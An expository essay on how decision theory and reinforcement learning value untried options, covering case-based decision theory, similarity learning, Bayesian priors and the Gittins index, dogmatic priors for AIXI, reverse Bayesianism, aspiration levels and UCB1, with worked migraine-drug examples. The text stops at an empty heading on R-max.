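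If C resembles only one option the agent has tried, it can't overtake B while B is still satisfactory, so the agent leaves B at the same aspiration level as before. This changes if C resembles several successful options. Suppose C has a similarity of 0.6 to both A and B. At H = 0 it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 10.8, which is more than either of them. The agent will therefore try C even though it is satisfied with what it has, which never happens under the 1995 formula. The 10.8 is a similarity-weighted total over twelve cases, so it doesn't imply that C will turn out especially well.

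Judging options by resemblance therefore solves Ann's problem with the first flat, but it doesn't help with an option that resembles no tried option, such as D, which still gets the default value.

### Learning what counts as similar

Gilboa and Schmeidler treat the similarity numbers as subjective, like the probabilities in Savage's theory, and expect them to differ between people. They also describe how experience can change them. Sarah, for example, knows only that Jim liked one of two new films, so she leans towards that one. She then recalls that they have never both liked any of the many films they have both seen, so she now counts Jim's approval against the film.

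Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish first-order induction, in which an agent uses past cases to judge a new one, from second-order induction, in which the agent uses them to learn which cases are relevant. Expertise involves both, since an expert knows many cases and also knows which comparisons to make. *Learning What is Similar* applies second-order induction to Barack Obama's election as American president. Before the election, race seemed important for predicting whether a candidate could win. Afterwards, people could conclude from the record that race was a less useful predictor than they had thought.

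The book has no formal model of second-order induction. Contiggiani, Delbianco and Tohmé (2021), in *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT*, suggest computing similarity from a list of features. Each past problem is a point on a grid, and its distance from another problem is the number of steps between them. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest distance on the grid.

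Their example is a person deciding whether to buy a phone with a 7-inch screen and 16 gigabytes of memory. The person remembers four earlier decisions, about phones with screens of 5 or 5.5 inches and memories of 16 or 32 gigabytes. The two phones the person bought gave satisfaction of 5 and 7, and each has a similarity of 1/3 to the new one, so buying is worth 5/3 + 7/3 = 4. Declining the other two gave satisfaction of 10 and 7, and those phones have similarities of 2/3 and 0 to the new one. Declining is therefore worth about 6.7, which is more than buying, so the person doesn't buy the phone.

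The method is easy to apply, but it relies on assumptions for the important judgements. Going from 5.5 to 7 inches counts as much as going from 5 to 5.5, and as much as doubling the memory. Adding the 7-inch phone also makes the old phones more similar to each other, from 0 to 1/3 for one pair, because it increases the largest distance on the grid. When a new feature appears, Contiggiani and colleagues give the old phones that lacked it an arbitrary value for it.

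The phone example also violates one of the axioms, which requires the similarity of two problems to be at least the sum of their similarities to any third problem. Before the 7-inch phone arrives, the smallest phone with the least memory has a similarity of 0 to the larger phone with more memory, but each has a similarity of 1/2 to the phone between them. The axioms therefore don't support the grid, which is better seen as a convenient recipe.

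### Estimating by distance

Statisticians have a more developed version of the same idea. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, consider an owner who wants to know what a house will sell for. No other house is quite like it, but the prices of similar houses are informative. The owner can estimate the price y from past prices y₁, y₂ and so on, by taking their average with similarities as weights:

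estimate of y = Σ s(xᵢ, x) yᵢ / Σ s(xᵢ, x)

Here x lists the attributes of the house and xᵢ those of a house already sold. Statisticians call the function s a kernel. If s is the same for all houses, the estimate is the simple average of all past sales. If s is zero except for houses with identical attributes, only exact matches count, and there may be none. Functions between these extremes use less relevant sales to make up for the shortage of relevant ones.

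In *Empirical Similarity*, the function s itself comes from the data. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, do this by giving each attribute a weight wⱼ and letting similarity fall with weighted distance:

s(x, x′) = exp(−Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

An attribute with a weight of zero is ignored, while options must match closely on a heavily weighted attribute to count as similar. To choose the weights, the agent hides each past result in turn, predicts it from the others, and looks for the weights with the smallest average squared error. The agent also adds a fixed penalty for every attribute it uses, which favours simpler similarity functions.

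Mary's red and white cars are an example. Suppose she hides the red car of make 3 in the first history, which was worth 1. If she goes only by make, she correctly predicts 1 from the white car of make 3. If she goes only by colour, she predicts −1 from the other red car. The same happens when she hides each of the other three cars, so she puts the weight on make. This is the second-order induction that the 1997 formula could not represent.

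A weighted average can never lie outside the range of past results, so an agent that relies on one will never expect an untried option to beat the best result it has seen. Suppose that doses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of a drug have produced benefits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Most doctors would expect a dose of 6 units to do better, at least if it seemed safe, but the weighted average for 6 units can't exceed 5. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not recognise trends.

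The average also doesn't show how weak a resemblance is, as in the averaging version of the case-based rule. Gaussian process regression, a standard method in statistics and machine learning, avoids this by giving an uncertainty with each estimate. The agent starts with the same expected payoff m and variance v for every option, and treats similarity as the correlation between two options' payoffs. If it observes a payoff of y, without error, from an option with similarity s to C, its estimate for C becomes m + s(y − m), and the variance falls to v(1 − s²).

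Suppose m is 2, B pays 4, and C has a similarity of 0.5 to B. The estimate for C is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and three quarters of the original variance remains. For an option unrelated to B, the estimate stays at 2 and the variance doesn't fall. If m equals the aspiration level H, the estimate for C exceeds m by s(y − H), the amount one case contributes to the case-based sum. If B pays 4 again, the case-based sum doubles, but the Gaussian process's estimate and variance for C don't change, because B's payoff was already known exactly.

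### Goodman's objection

All these methods depend on which attributes the agent considers. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that this makes similarity nearly useless as an explanation. Any two things are alike in some respect. Saying that one thing resembles another is therefore uninformative until we specify how, and once we do, the word "similar" adds nothing.

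The objection has practical consequences for the doctor with two familiar migraine drugs and an untried third. The familiar drugs succeeded in 12 and 8 of 20 patients each, so at an aspiration level of 0.7 they are worth 12 − 14 = −2 and 8 − 14 = −6. Suppose the third drug is chemically related to the first but works on the same receptor as the second. If the doctor goes by chemistry and sets its similarity to the first drug at 0.5, it is worth −1 and the doctor tries it. If the doctor goes by receptor instead and sets its similarity to the second drug at 0.5, it is worth −3 on the same records, and the doctor stays with the first drug.

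Gilboa and Schmeidler partially answer this by arguing that rival approaches need judgements of similarity too. Someone who asks for the success rate of an operation wants the rate among patients like themselves, not among everyone who ever had it, and must decide what "like" means. If they define it too narrowly, no patients are left, because no two bodies are identical. This seems right, but it shows only that the difficulty is widespread.

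A better reply is that the agent can start with any attributes and keep those that would have predicted past results. If chemistry predicts how well drugs work and the colour of the tablet doesn't, the data will eventually show it, whatever the doctor believed at first. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler even suggest that a similarity function estimated this way could be used to define objective probabilities.

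Argenziano and Gilboa prove that this reply works when the outcome depends on a fixed list of attributes, in a way that doesn't change over time. As observations accumulate, the functions that fit best will almost certainly use exactly the attributes that matter, and will give nearly the same predictions. Their example is the boiling point of water. People can repeat the experiment as often as they like, and only a few conditions, such as air pressure, could plausibly matter.

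Some problems, such as predicting whether a revolution will succeed, involve many attributes and few observations. With enough attributes, some will fit the past almost perfectly by chance. Argenziano and Gilboa show that in such cases different sets of attributes will very probably fit about equally well, so two reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree about what is similar. Finding the best weights is also an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

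The doctor's problem is closer to the revolution than to the boiling water, because the results for 40 patients cover only two drugs. Any attribute on which the drugs differ, from chemistry to packaging, could equally well explain why one had 12 successes and the other 8. More patients on the same two drugs wouldn't show which attributes matter. The doctor needs results from many drugs for that. A pharmacologist with records of several hundred drugs is in a much better position to answer Goodman.

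Even a large record helps little with the first case that differs from all the others in some new way, such as the six-year-old with migraine whose doctor has treated only adults. Age group never varied among the earlier patients, so no weight on it could have improved a past prediction. Because there is a penalty for each attribute used, the best-fitting function gives age group a weight of zero and treats the child as an adult. A positive finite weight would not change the estimate, because it would reduce every past patient's similarity to the child by the same proportion, which cancels out in the average. An infinite weight would make all the similarities zero, and Argenziano and Gilboa's formula would then return an arbitrary constant, which they include only so that the estimate is always defined.

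The doctor may be able to do a little better than an arbitrary constant. A drug with a completely new mechanism still resembles earlier drugs in that they were once new too. If the doctor remembers 30 such drugs and 6 of them turned out better than the existing treatment, that is some evidence about the next one. The resemblance is very thin, and Goodman could fairly ask why the doctor should group the drugs by novelty and not by something else.

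## Putting prior probabilities on untried and unforeseen options

To a Bayesian, an untried option differs from a familiar one only in how uncertain the agent is about it, so it needs no special rule. A Bayesian gives every possibility a probability, called the prior, before the evidence comes in and revises it as results arrive. If 6 of the last 30 new migraine drugs turned out better than the existing treatment, a doctor's natural prior that the next one will be better is 6/30, or 0.2. An untried option is worth its expected utility under the prior, plus the value of what the agent would learn by trying it.

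### What a trial is worth

Suppose the doctor has one patient with recurring migraines. The doctor is sure that the first drug relieves 60 per cent of this patient's attacks. The third drug will relieve either all of the attacks or none of them, and the doctor's prior that it works is 0.2. For one attack, the third drug is worth 0.2 and the first is worth 0.6, so the doctor should prescribe the first.

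If more attacks are coming, trying the third drug once costs 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 of a relieved attack. With probability 0.2 the trial reveals a drug that does better by 0.4 on every later attack, which is an expected gain of 0.08 each time. With probability 0.8 the doctor goes back to the first drug and loses nothing more. Over n attacks, the two plans relieve on average

- first drug throughout: 0.6n
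- third drug first, then whichever is better: 0.2n + 0.8 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.68n − 0.48

| Attacks still to come | First drug throughout | Third drug first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 13.12 |

The doctor should try the third drug if the patient will have more than six attacks. This threshold depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the trial loses 0.55 and gains only 0.02 per later attack, so it is worthwhile only if the patient will have at least 29 attacks.

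The trial is valuable only because its result could change what the doctor prescribes. If the third drug could relieve at most half the attacks, no result would make the doctor switch, and trying it would be a pure loss.

### The Gittins index

One trial usually doesn't settle how good a drug is, and there may be several untried drugs. The doctor would then need a plan for every possible sequence of results, and the number of sequences grows quickly. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, an agent can instead score each option separately and always choose the one with the highest score.

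To find an option's score, now known as its Gittins index, imagine that the agent could retire at any time to a fixed payment of λ per round. The index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between retiring now and choosing the option at least once more, with the right to retire later. In symbols,

G = max over stopping rules τ of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ]

where both sums run over the rounds before the agent stops, and rₜ is the payoff in round t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. It can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.

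For the patient with recurring migraines, the third drug relieves every attack with probability p. Otherwise it fails once and the doctor retires to λ. The doctor is indifferent when λ = p + (1 − p)γλ, so the index is p / (1 − (1 − p)γ). With p at 0.2 and γ at 0.9, the index is about 0.71, above 0.6, so the doctor tries the drug. With γ at 0.5, it is 0.33, and the doctor does not. The choice changes at γ = 5/6, where the expected number of attacks is six, as in the table.

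Now suppose the doctor thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The drug's expected success rate is 0.5, but its index at γ = 0.9 is about 0.70, because the doctor can keep the drug if it does well and drop it if it does badly. If the first trial fails, the index falls to about 0.50 and the doctor returns to the first drug for good. A drug that relieves 75 per cent of attacks will fail on its first trial a quarter of the time, so even a doctor who follows the best plan will sometimes abandon the best drug after one bad result.

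Gittins's theorem requires that the agent choose one option per round, that the other options stay unchanged, and that a result from one option carry no information about another. It also requires a constant discount factor and no fixed final round. Few real problems meet all these conditions. If two drugs are chemically related, for example, a success with one raises the doctor's estimate for the other. With a fixed number of patients and several uncertain drugs, the index generally only approximates the best Bayesian plan. That plan still exists in these cases, but the agent may be unable to compute it.

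### What the prior has to supply

The example needed only one prior probability because the third drug had only two possible outcomes. In general, the agent needs a list of the ways each option might pay off, a probability for each, and an account of how results from one option bear on the others. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that Savage's axioms don't help the agent choose these numbers. They also argue that many interesting problems have too many states for later evidence to correct a bad prior.

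Goodman's objection applies to priors too, since the doctor's figure of 0.2 depends on treating those 30 drugs as the right group to count.

A prior on an untried option is especially hard to check, because the best evidence usually comes from trying the option, and the prior determines whether the agent tries it.

### A prior that rules out exploration

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how serious this problem can be for AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, and more to environments with shorter programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. For pure prediction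 this choice matters little, because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts.

Their proof assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always prescribe the first drug". They construct an environment that behaves just as the agent ordinarily expects while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the agent's ordinary expectations a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

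If ε is 0.1, the agent is about 91 per cent sure that any departure from the policy will ruin it. Following the policy never changes this belief, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent departs. A departure can yield at most 1, and only if the ordinary expectations are right, so its expected value is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The agent will therefore stay with the policy whenever it expects the policy to yield more than 0.1, even if another option would yield 1 every time.

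In a bandit problem, this prior can keep the agent on any option whose expected payoff isn't close to zero. In a task that rewards the agent for guessing the next binary digit, it may follow a policy that gets only one digit in three right, although random guessing would get half. This doesn't contradict Gittins's theorem, which applies when the agent is certain that trying one option leaves the others unharmed. The dogmatic agent doesn't believe it is facing a bandit problem, even if it is.

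The theorem shows that such priors exist, not that ordinary priors behave this way. Leike and Hutter call the Turing machines behind their examples unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal allows only machines that a short program can translate to and from a reference machine, but this moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another troublesome prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

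Leike and Hutter state that the problem affects Bayesian learners generally, not just AIXI, if the designer can weight the prior in any way at all. An exception is an agent whose horizon keeps growing and that knows it can always return to any situation it has left. Such an agent eventually does as well as one that knew its environment from the start. The dogmatic prior works by making an agent believe it risks a loss it could never recover from, but this agent knows that no such loss is possible.

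Designers can also make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a method that eventually performs well on average in every computable environment, whichever Turing machine is used. To do so, an agent using BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A Bayesian could fairly object that an agent that is 91 per cent sure of ruin ought not to explore. Forcing it to explore makes sense only if the designer has reason to distrust its prior.

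### Outcomes and options nobody foresaw

Even a sensible prior covers only the possibilities the agent has thought of. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who could consider drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not discovering a new continent. Under their rule, "reverse Bayesianism", an agent that discovers a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of those it already knew about.

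Suppose the doctor has only the first two drugs and, for the next patient, assigns probability 0.24 to both working, 0.36 to only the first working, 0.16 to only the second, and 0.24 to neither. The doctor then learns that a migraine drug can destroy the sense of smell. Each drug now has three possible outcomes, so there are nine states instead of four. If the doctor gives the five new states a total probability of 0.1, the old four must each shrink by a tenth, to 0.216, 0.324, 0.144 and 0.216. The rule doesn't determine whether the new states' total should be 0.1 or 0.5.

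Adding a new option, by contrast, splits the existing states. When the third drug appears, each of the four original states becomes two, one where the drug works and one where it doesn't. The probabilities of the two must add up to the old probability, but the rule doesn't fix how to divide it. The doctor could give the third drug a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent chance of working and satisfy the rule either way. Reverse Bayesianism therefore preserves the doctor's beliefs about the old drugs, but doesn't determine the value of the new one.

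Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either. Economists infer the prior from a person's preferences, and they can infer the new probabilities the same way. This is a fair defence of a theory that describes choices, but it is little help to a doctor who is trying to form a preference.

Before a discovery, the agent in this model acts as if there were nothing left to discover, so it has no reason to look for surprises or guard against them. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, changed this by adding an outcome called "none of the above". The agent can't describe this outcome, but can give it a probability and a utility. The utility is high if the unknown excites the agent and low if it frightens it.

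Karni and Vierø give the example of a choice between an established medication and a newly approved one that did better in tests. Suppose relief is worth 1 and no relief is worth 0. The old drug works with probability 0.6 and has no unforeseen effects. The new one works with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2, and has some unforeseen effect with probability 0.1. If the unforeseen effect has utility u, the new drug is worth 0.7 + 0.1u, which is more than 0.6 only if u is above −1. A patient for whom u is −3 will take the old drug, even while betting that the new one is more likely to bring relief. Karni and Vierø suggest that an observer could detect from this combination of choices that someone is worried about the unforeseen.

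After a discovery, this agent may expect more surprises or fewer. Karni and Vierø observe that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, while learning the structure of DNA opened up new questions. Their model allows both reactions and gives no reason to prefer either. They leave the question of how an agent might anticipate new options for later work. The agent can therefore allow for unknown effects of a drug it has heard of, but not for drugs that nobody has thought of yet.

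Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, find reverse Bayesianism compelling under its advocates' assumptions, but deny that rationality requires it in general. In one of their examples, a filmgoer doesn't know whether tonight's film is in French or German, or whether it is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. Suppose the filmgoer thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely, but now reflects that this cinema prefers films with easy dialogue and that thrillers tend to have it. It seems reasonable to conclude that a thriller is more likely, but reverse Bayesianism requires the two to stay equally likely.

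A defender could reply that the filmgoer first noticed a new possibility and then, as a separate step, drew on old evidence about the cinema. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the two steps can be cleanly separated. In their view, growing awareness replaces the whole set of possibilities and can change how any of the old ones relate to each other, so no general rule can pick out the beliefs that should stay fixed. Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that we need an account of how the agent's awareness changes before we can state a rule for its probabilities.

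In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson keep only a restricted form of reverse Bayesianism. They accept that an agent can't predict what it will become aware of, but think it can often predict that it will become aware of something. Their principle of Awareness Reflection ties the agent's present beliefs to the beliefs it expects to have after its awareness grows. Suppose a doctor is 70 per cent confident in a new drug, but expects this confidence to average 60 per cent once problems that nobody has yet imagined have come to light. Under the principle, the doctor should be only 60 per cent confident now.

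This principle gives the doctor something to do before the discovery, but it doesn't supply the 60 per cent. Past surprises are an obvious source for that figure. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist, modelled on a real episode in Australia in the 1920s, who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus and overlooks the possibility that it will eat native plants as well. In the real episode the moth destroyed the cactus and caused no trouble, but some other introduced species did. A conservationist today can't list everything a new species might do, but can count how many earlier releases had effects that nobody had listed.

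### Translating between priors and cases

The conservationist who gets a prior by counting past releases is reasoning from cases, so the two theories may be closer than they look. Gilboa and Schmeidler show how to turn expected utility into case-based choice. For every state and option, the agent adds to its memory a hypothetical case in which it chose that option in that state, and gives the case a similarity equal to the state's probability. For the patient with recurring migraines, the third drug has a case of success with similarity 0.2 and a case of failure with similarity 0.8. If relief has utility 1 and failure 0, the case-based sum is 0.2, the same as the expected utility for a single attack.

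The default value disappears in this translation because every option has a full set of hypothetical cases, so none is untried. The aspiration level also stops affecting the choice, because the similarities for each option add up to 1, as probabilities do.

An economist can also translate case-based behaviour into Bayesian terms, by describing a doctor who never tries the third drug as a Bayesian with a low enough prior for it. Matsui (2000), in *Expected utility and case-based reasoning*, proved an equivalence between the two theories with a construction that needs no hypothetical cases. It is therefore hard to find behaviour that only one of them can explain. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that it is better to ask which theory is more convenient for a given problem.

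Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that case-based choice is often easier to use because it needs less hypothetical thinking. Suppose a doctor can prescribe three drugs, each of which either works or fails. There are 2³ = 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign one of the two outcomes to every state. Savage's method of finding the doctor's probabilities requires the doctor to rank all 256, although only three correspond to drugs the doctor can prescribe. Gilboa and Schmeidler also imagine President Clinton deciding what to do about Bosnia. He accepts Savage's axioms but asks how to form a prior over the vast set of possible states.

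This argument is persuasive for Bosnia, where nobody could give a sensible probability to every possible course of the war. It is much less persuasive for the doctor, who needed only one probability and a count of future attacks. The fixed default is simpler still, but only because it leaves out both numbers, which the doctor most needs to know.

The 2020 model by Gilboa and colleagues combines reasoning from theories with reasoning from past cases. An option's value is its expected utility under the agent's theories plus a contribution from the option's own record. An untried option has no record, so its value depends only on the theories. The model measures utility relative to a neutral payoff, which works like the aspiration level in case-based decision theory.

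Suppose the neutral payoff is 0.5, so that relief counts +0.5 and failure −0.5. The doctor's theories predict a success rate of 0.65 for the third drug and 0.6 for the first, which makes them worth 0.15 and 0.10. The first drug also has a record of 12 successes and 8 failures. If each case has a weight of 0.05, the record adds 0.05 × (6 − 4) = 0.10, which brings the first drug to 0.20, and the doctor chooses it. If each case has a weight of 0.01, the first drug gets 0.12 and the doctor tries the third. Gilboa and colleagues treat such differences in weight as differences in cognitive style. Their general model also lets each additional case count for less, since 100 further successes add little to the first 100.

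Gilboa and colleagues illustrate how a surprise shifts weight from theories to cases with the example of a market analyst who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, predicted a 7 per cent fall in American share prices from what had happened after Pearl Harbor and similar attacks. The forecast was quite accurate. But past cases don't help an agent value an option it has never tried. As the weight on the first drug's record grows, the theories' estimate for the third drug matters less, and the doctor's choice depends more on whether the first drug's past results were better than neutral. That is the rule Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1995, so an agent whose theories have just failed will treat untried options much as if it had never had theories about them.

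## Valuing untried options highly so that they get tried

When an agent averages its past results, its aspiration level H is its default estimate for anything new. The agent values a tried option at its average payoff minus H, and an untried option at 0. Adding H to every value leaves the ranking unchanged, and makes each tried option worth its average payoff and each untried option worth H. For example, suppose two familiar migraine drugs relieved 60 and 40 per cent of patients. A doctor whose aspiration level is 0.7 finds both disappointing and tries a third, just as she would if she assumed that a new drug relieves 70 per cent of patients until the results show otherwise.

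If H is above every payoff on offer, this estimate is optimistic and the agent will try everything, because each option it tries pays less than it expects from the untried ones. An agent that adds up its past results also tries everything. In the earlier example with payoffs of 3, 6 and 9 and H fixed at 10, the averaging agent stays with the option that pays 9 after trying all three, while the adding agent keeps rotating among them.

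### An aspiration level that moves with experience

A level that suits one problem will be wrong for another, and the agent can't know in advance which problem it faces. In 1996 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed letting the level adjust. They call an agent "realistic" if it moves its level towards the best average payoff it has found so far:

Hₜ = αHₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)Xₜ

Here Xₜ is the highest average payoff among the options tried before round t, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The higher α is, the more slowly the level moves. If α is 0.9, an old level of 20 and a best average of 10 give a new level of 19. The agent still chooses by the summed formula, but it judges all its past results by the current level, so a payoff that was disappointing at first can later count as satisfactory.

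The agent must also be "ambitious". It can start with a high level, or it can occasionally set the level a fixed amount h above the best average so far. In the second case, the raises never stop, but they become so rare that the share of rounds with a raise tends to zero. For example, the agent could raise the level in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives 10 raises in the first 100 rounds and 1,000 in the first million.

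The theorems cover bandit problems with a finite number of options, where each option's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance. The best options are those with the highest mean.

- High start: choose any probability below 1, such as 0.99. There is a starting level such that, from that level or any higher one, the share of rounds the agent spends on the best options tends to 1 with at least that probability.
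- Occasional raises: from any starting level and with any h above 0, that share tends to 1 with probability 1.

The guarantee for a high start is weaker, and Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations". The starting level required depends on payoffs the agent doesn't know, so any particular level will be too low for some problem. The agent can make the raises without knowing the payoffs in advance, because it sets each raise relative to what it has already found.

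### The theorems step by step

Suppose three options always pay 3, 6 and 9 respectively, α is one half, and the agent starts with an aspiration level of 20. It happens to pick the 3 first. Its level falls to (20 + 3)/2 = 11.5, which makes the 3 worth −8.5, so the agent tries the 6. The level falls to (11.5 + 6)/2 = 8.75, which makes the 6 worth −2.75, so the agent tries the 9. The level then moves to 8.875. This makes the 9 satisfactory, so the agent stays with it while the level rises towards 9.

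If the agent starts at 8 and again picks the 3 first, the level drops to 5.5. It then tries the 6, which raises the level to 5.75. The 6 is now satisfactory, so the agent stays with it forever. The starting level was well above 6, but the early payoff of 3 lowered it too fast.

Occasional raises lead even an agent that starts at 0 to better options. Suppose h is 1 and the agent picks the 3 in the first four rounds, as its level climbs towards 3. A raise in round 5 sets the level at 4, which makes the 3 worth 4 × (3 − 4) = −4, so the agent tries the 6. The next level is 5, so it stays with the 6. A raise in round 10 sets the level at 7, and the agent finds the 9. If another raise in round 20 sets the level at 10, the agent keeps the 9, which still has the highest value. If the next raise comes in round 40, the agent has used the 9 in 30 rounds, which makes it worth −30, while the 6 has only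 five cases and is worth 5 × (6 − 10) = −20. The agent goes back to the 6 for one round and then returns to the 9. These lapses never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

An agent that starts with an aspiration level of 0 and has no ambition keeps whichever option it picked first, even if that is the 3. If an agent has high aspirations but no realism, it never lowers them, and all the options seem about equally bad. The table shows how it would divide its rounds in the long run at various fixed aspiration levels, using the rule that each option's frequency is inversely proportional to its shortfall.

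| Fixed aspiration level | Rounds on the 3 | Rounds on the 6 | Rounds on the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.3% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| 20 | 26.6% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| 9.01 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% |

The rows also show how a realistic agent behaves when its level starts high and falls slowly. At first it samples everything almost evenly, then it concentrates on the 9 as the level approaches 9 from above.

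Random payoffs make the proof harder, because one trial no longer reveals how good an option is. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that while the aspiration level stays far above all likely payoffs, the agent never uses any option more than twice as often as another, so each gets enough trials for its average to come close to its mean. The level must stay high throughout these trials, even though it falls in every round. For two drugs that each need ten trials, with payoffs of 0 or 1, the starting level in their proof is about 136 if α is 0.9 and over two trillion if α is 0.5. Lower starting levels will often work, but nobody would find a safe one by asking what a patient can reasonably hope for.

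### Why the agent adds but aims at the average

The agent in these theorems chooses by the sum of past results but adjusts its aspiration level, H, by the best average. Choosing by the average as well could make it abandon the better option. Suppose an old drug always gives 0.6 of full relief, and a new one gives full relief in 75 per cent of attacks and none in the rest. If the new drug fails on its first trial, its average is 0 against the old drug's 0.6. Changing H shifts both averages by the same amount, so the old drug stays ahead and the agent never tries the new one again, even though it is better.

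Under the summed rule, a raise with h = 1 sets the level at 1.6. The new drug is worth −1.6, and the old drug is worth −1 for each time the agent has used it. After two uses the old drug has the lower value, so the agent tries the new one again. The agent returns to neglected options because the formula counts how often an option has disappointed as well as by how much, a feature that looked foolish with a fixed level.

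If the level is adjusted by the sum, it may not settle, and Gilboa and Schmeidler doubt that either pure rule finds the best option in the long run. They defend the mixture with the example of a person who eats out every day. This person uses the sum to choose where to eat tonight, which may rule out yesterday's restaurant, and the average to choose which restaurant to recommend to a guest with one evening in town. The example makes the mixture less arbitrary, but the mixture works only if the agent's wish for variety happens to produce the right amount of exploration.

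The results have other limits. With infinitely many options, an agent with high aspirations can go on trying new ones forever, unless it can judge them by their resemblance to those it has tried. The high-start theorem also fails if the agent remembers only how each result felt at the time, because an early disappointment with the best option could then stop the agent from ever choosing it again. The theorem on occasional raises still holds in that case. Neither theorem establishes how quickly the agent learns to choose the best option, so they offer little assurance to a patient with 20 attacks ahead.

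One advantage over the Bayesian approach is that the agent doesn't need a prior, which could be wrong. An agent that keeps raising its aspirations will try the third drug whatever it believes about the drug, which is reassuring only if trying it can't kill the patient.

### Optimistic starting values

Computer scientists arrived at the same device separately. Many learning programs keep a running estimate for each option and update it after every payoff by a rule that appears in lecture slides by Kang:

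new estimate = old estimate + step size × (payoff − old estimate)

Suppose every estimate starts at 5 and the step size is one half. After one try, the estimate for an option that gives a reward of 1 drops to 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3, and the estimate for one that gives a reward of 4 drops to 4.5. An untried option's estimate stays at 5, so a program that always picks the option with the highest estimate will try it next. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this method optimistic initial values.

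The step size determines how long the optimism lasts. If the estimate is a simple average of past payoffs, the first payoff replaces the starting value, so each option gets only one guaranteed trial. With a step size of one half, the weight of the starting value in the estimate halves with each trial.

The method has the same weakness as a high starting aspiration level, because someone must know what counts as high. It also works badly when payoffs are random. Suppose one option always pays 3, while another pays 8 half the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 4. Both estimates start at 5. If the second option pays 0 on its first trial, its estimate falls to 2.5. The steady option's estimate sinks towards 3 but never below it, so the program never returns to the better option. This happens at least half the time. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* describes this failure,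 and adds that inflated starting values slow learning even when they do no other harm. One remedy is to add occasional random choices.

### Upper confidence bounds

A better remedy is to let the optimism depend on how much evidence there is. In 2002 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published UCB1, a rule that scores each option by an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest mean payoff that the evidence leaves plausible. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, write the score as

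average payoff + c√(log t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and c sets the strength of the optimism. The agent tries every option once and then always picks the highest score.

With c = 1, the doctor's records after 40 patients give the first drug a score of 0.6 + √(3.69/20), or about 1.03, and the second about 0.83. The doctor has to try the third drug once. If it fails, it still scores 1.93, because a single failure is weak evidence. The doctor returns to the first drug only after the third has failed four times in a row and its score has fallen to 0.97. In the earlier example, a doctor who followed the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.9 gave up after one failure.

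Even then, the doctor will eventually return to the third drug. The logarithm keeps growing while the drug's n stays at 4, so the drug's score will pass the others again. This has the same effect as the occasional raises in the 1996 theorem, and the doctor's returns to the drug become rarer in much the same way.

Auer and colleagues also proved how fast the rule learns, which the 1996 theorems leave open. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and c is √2, the expected number of times the agent picks an option that is worse by Δ is at most about 8 log T/Δ² over T rounds. For drugs that relieve 75 and 60 per cent of patients, the bound is about 3,300 prescriptions of the worse drug in the first 10,000 and about 4,900 in the first million. Regret thus grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that no rule that does well across all such problems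 can do fundamentally better. The proof for UCB1 assumes that each option's payoffs come independently from a distribution that never changes, and that a bad trial lowers only that round's payoff.

### R-max

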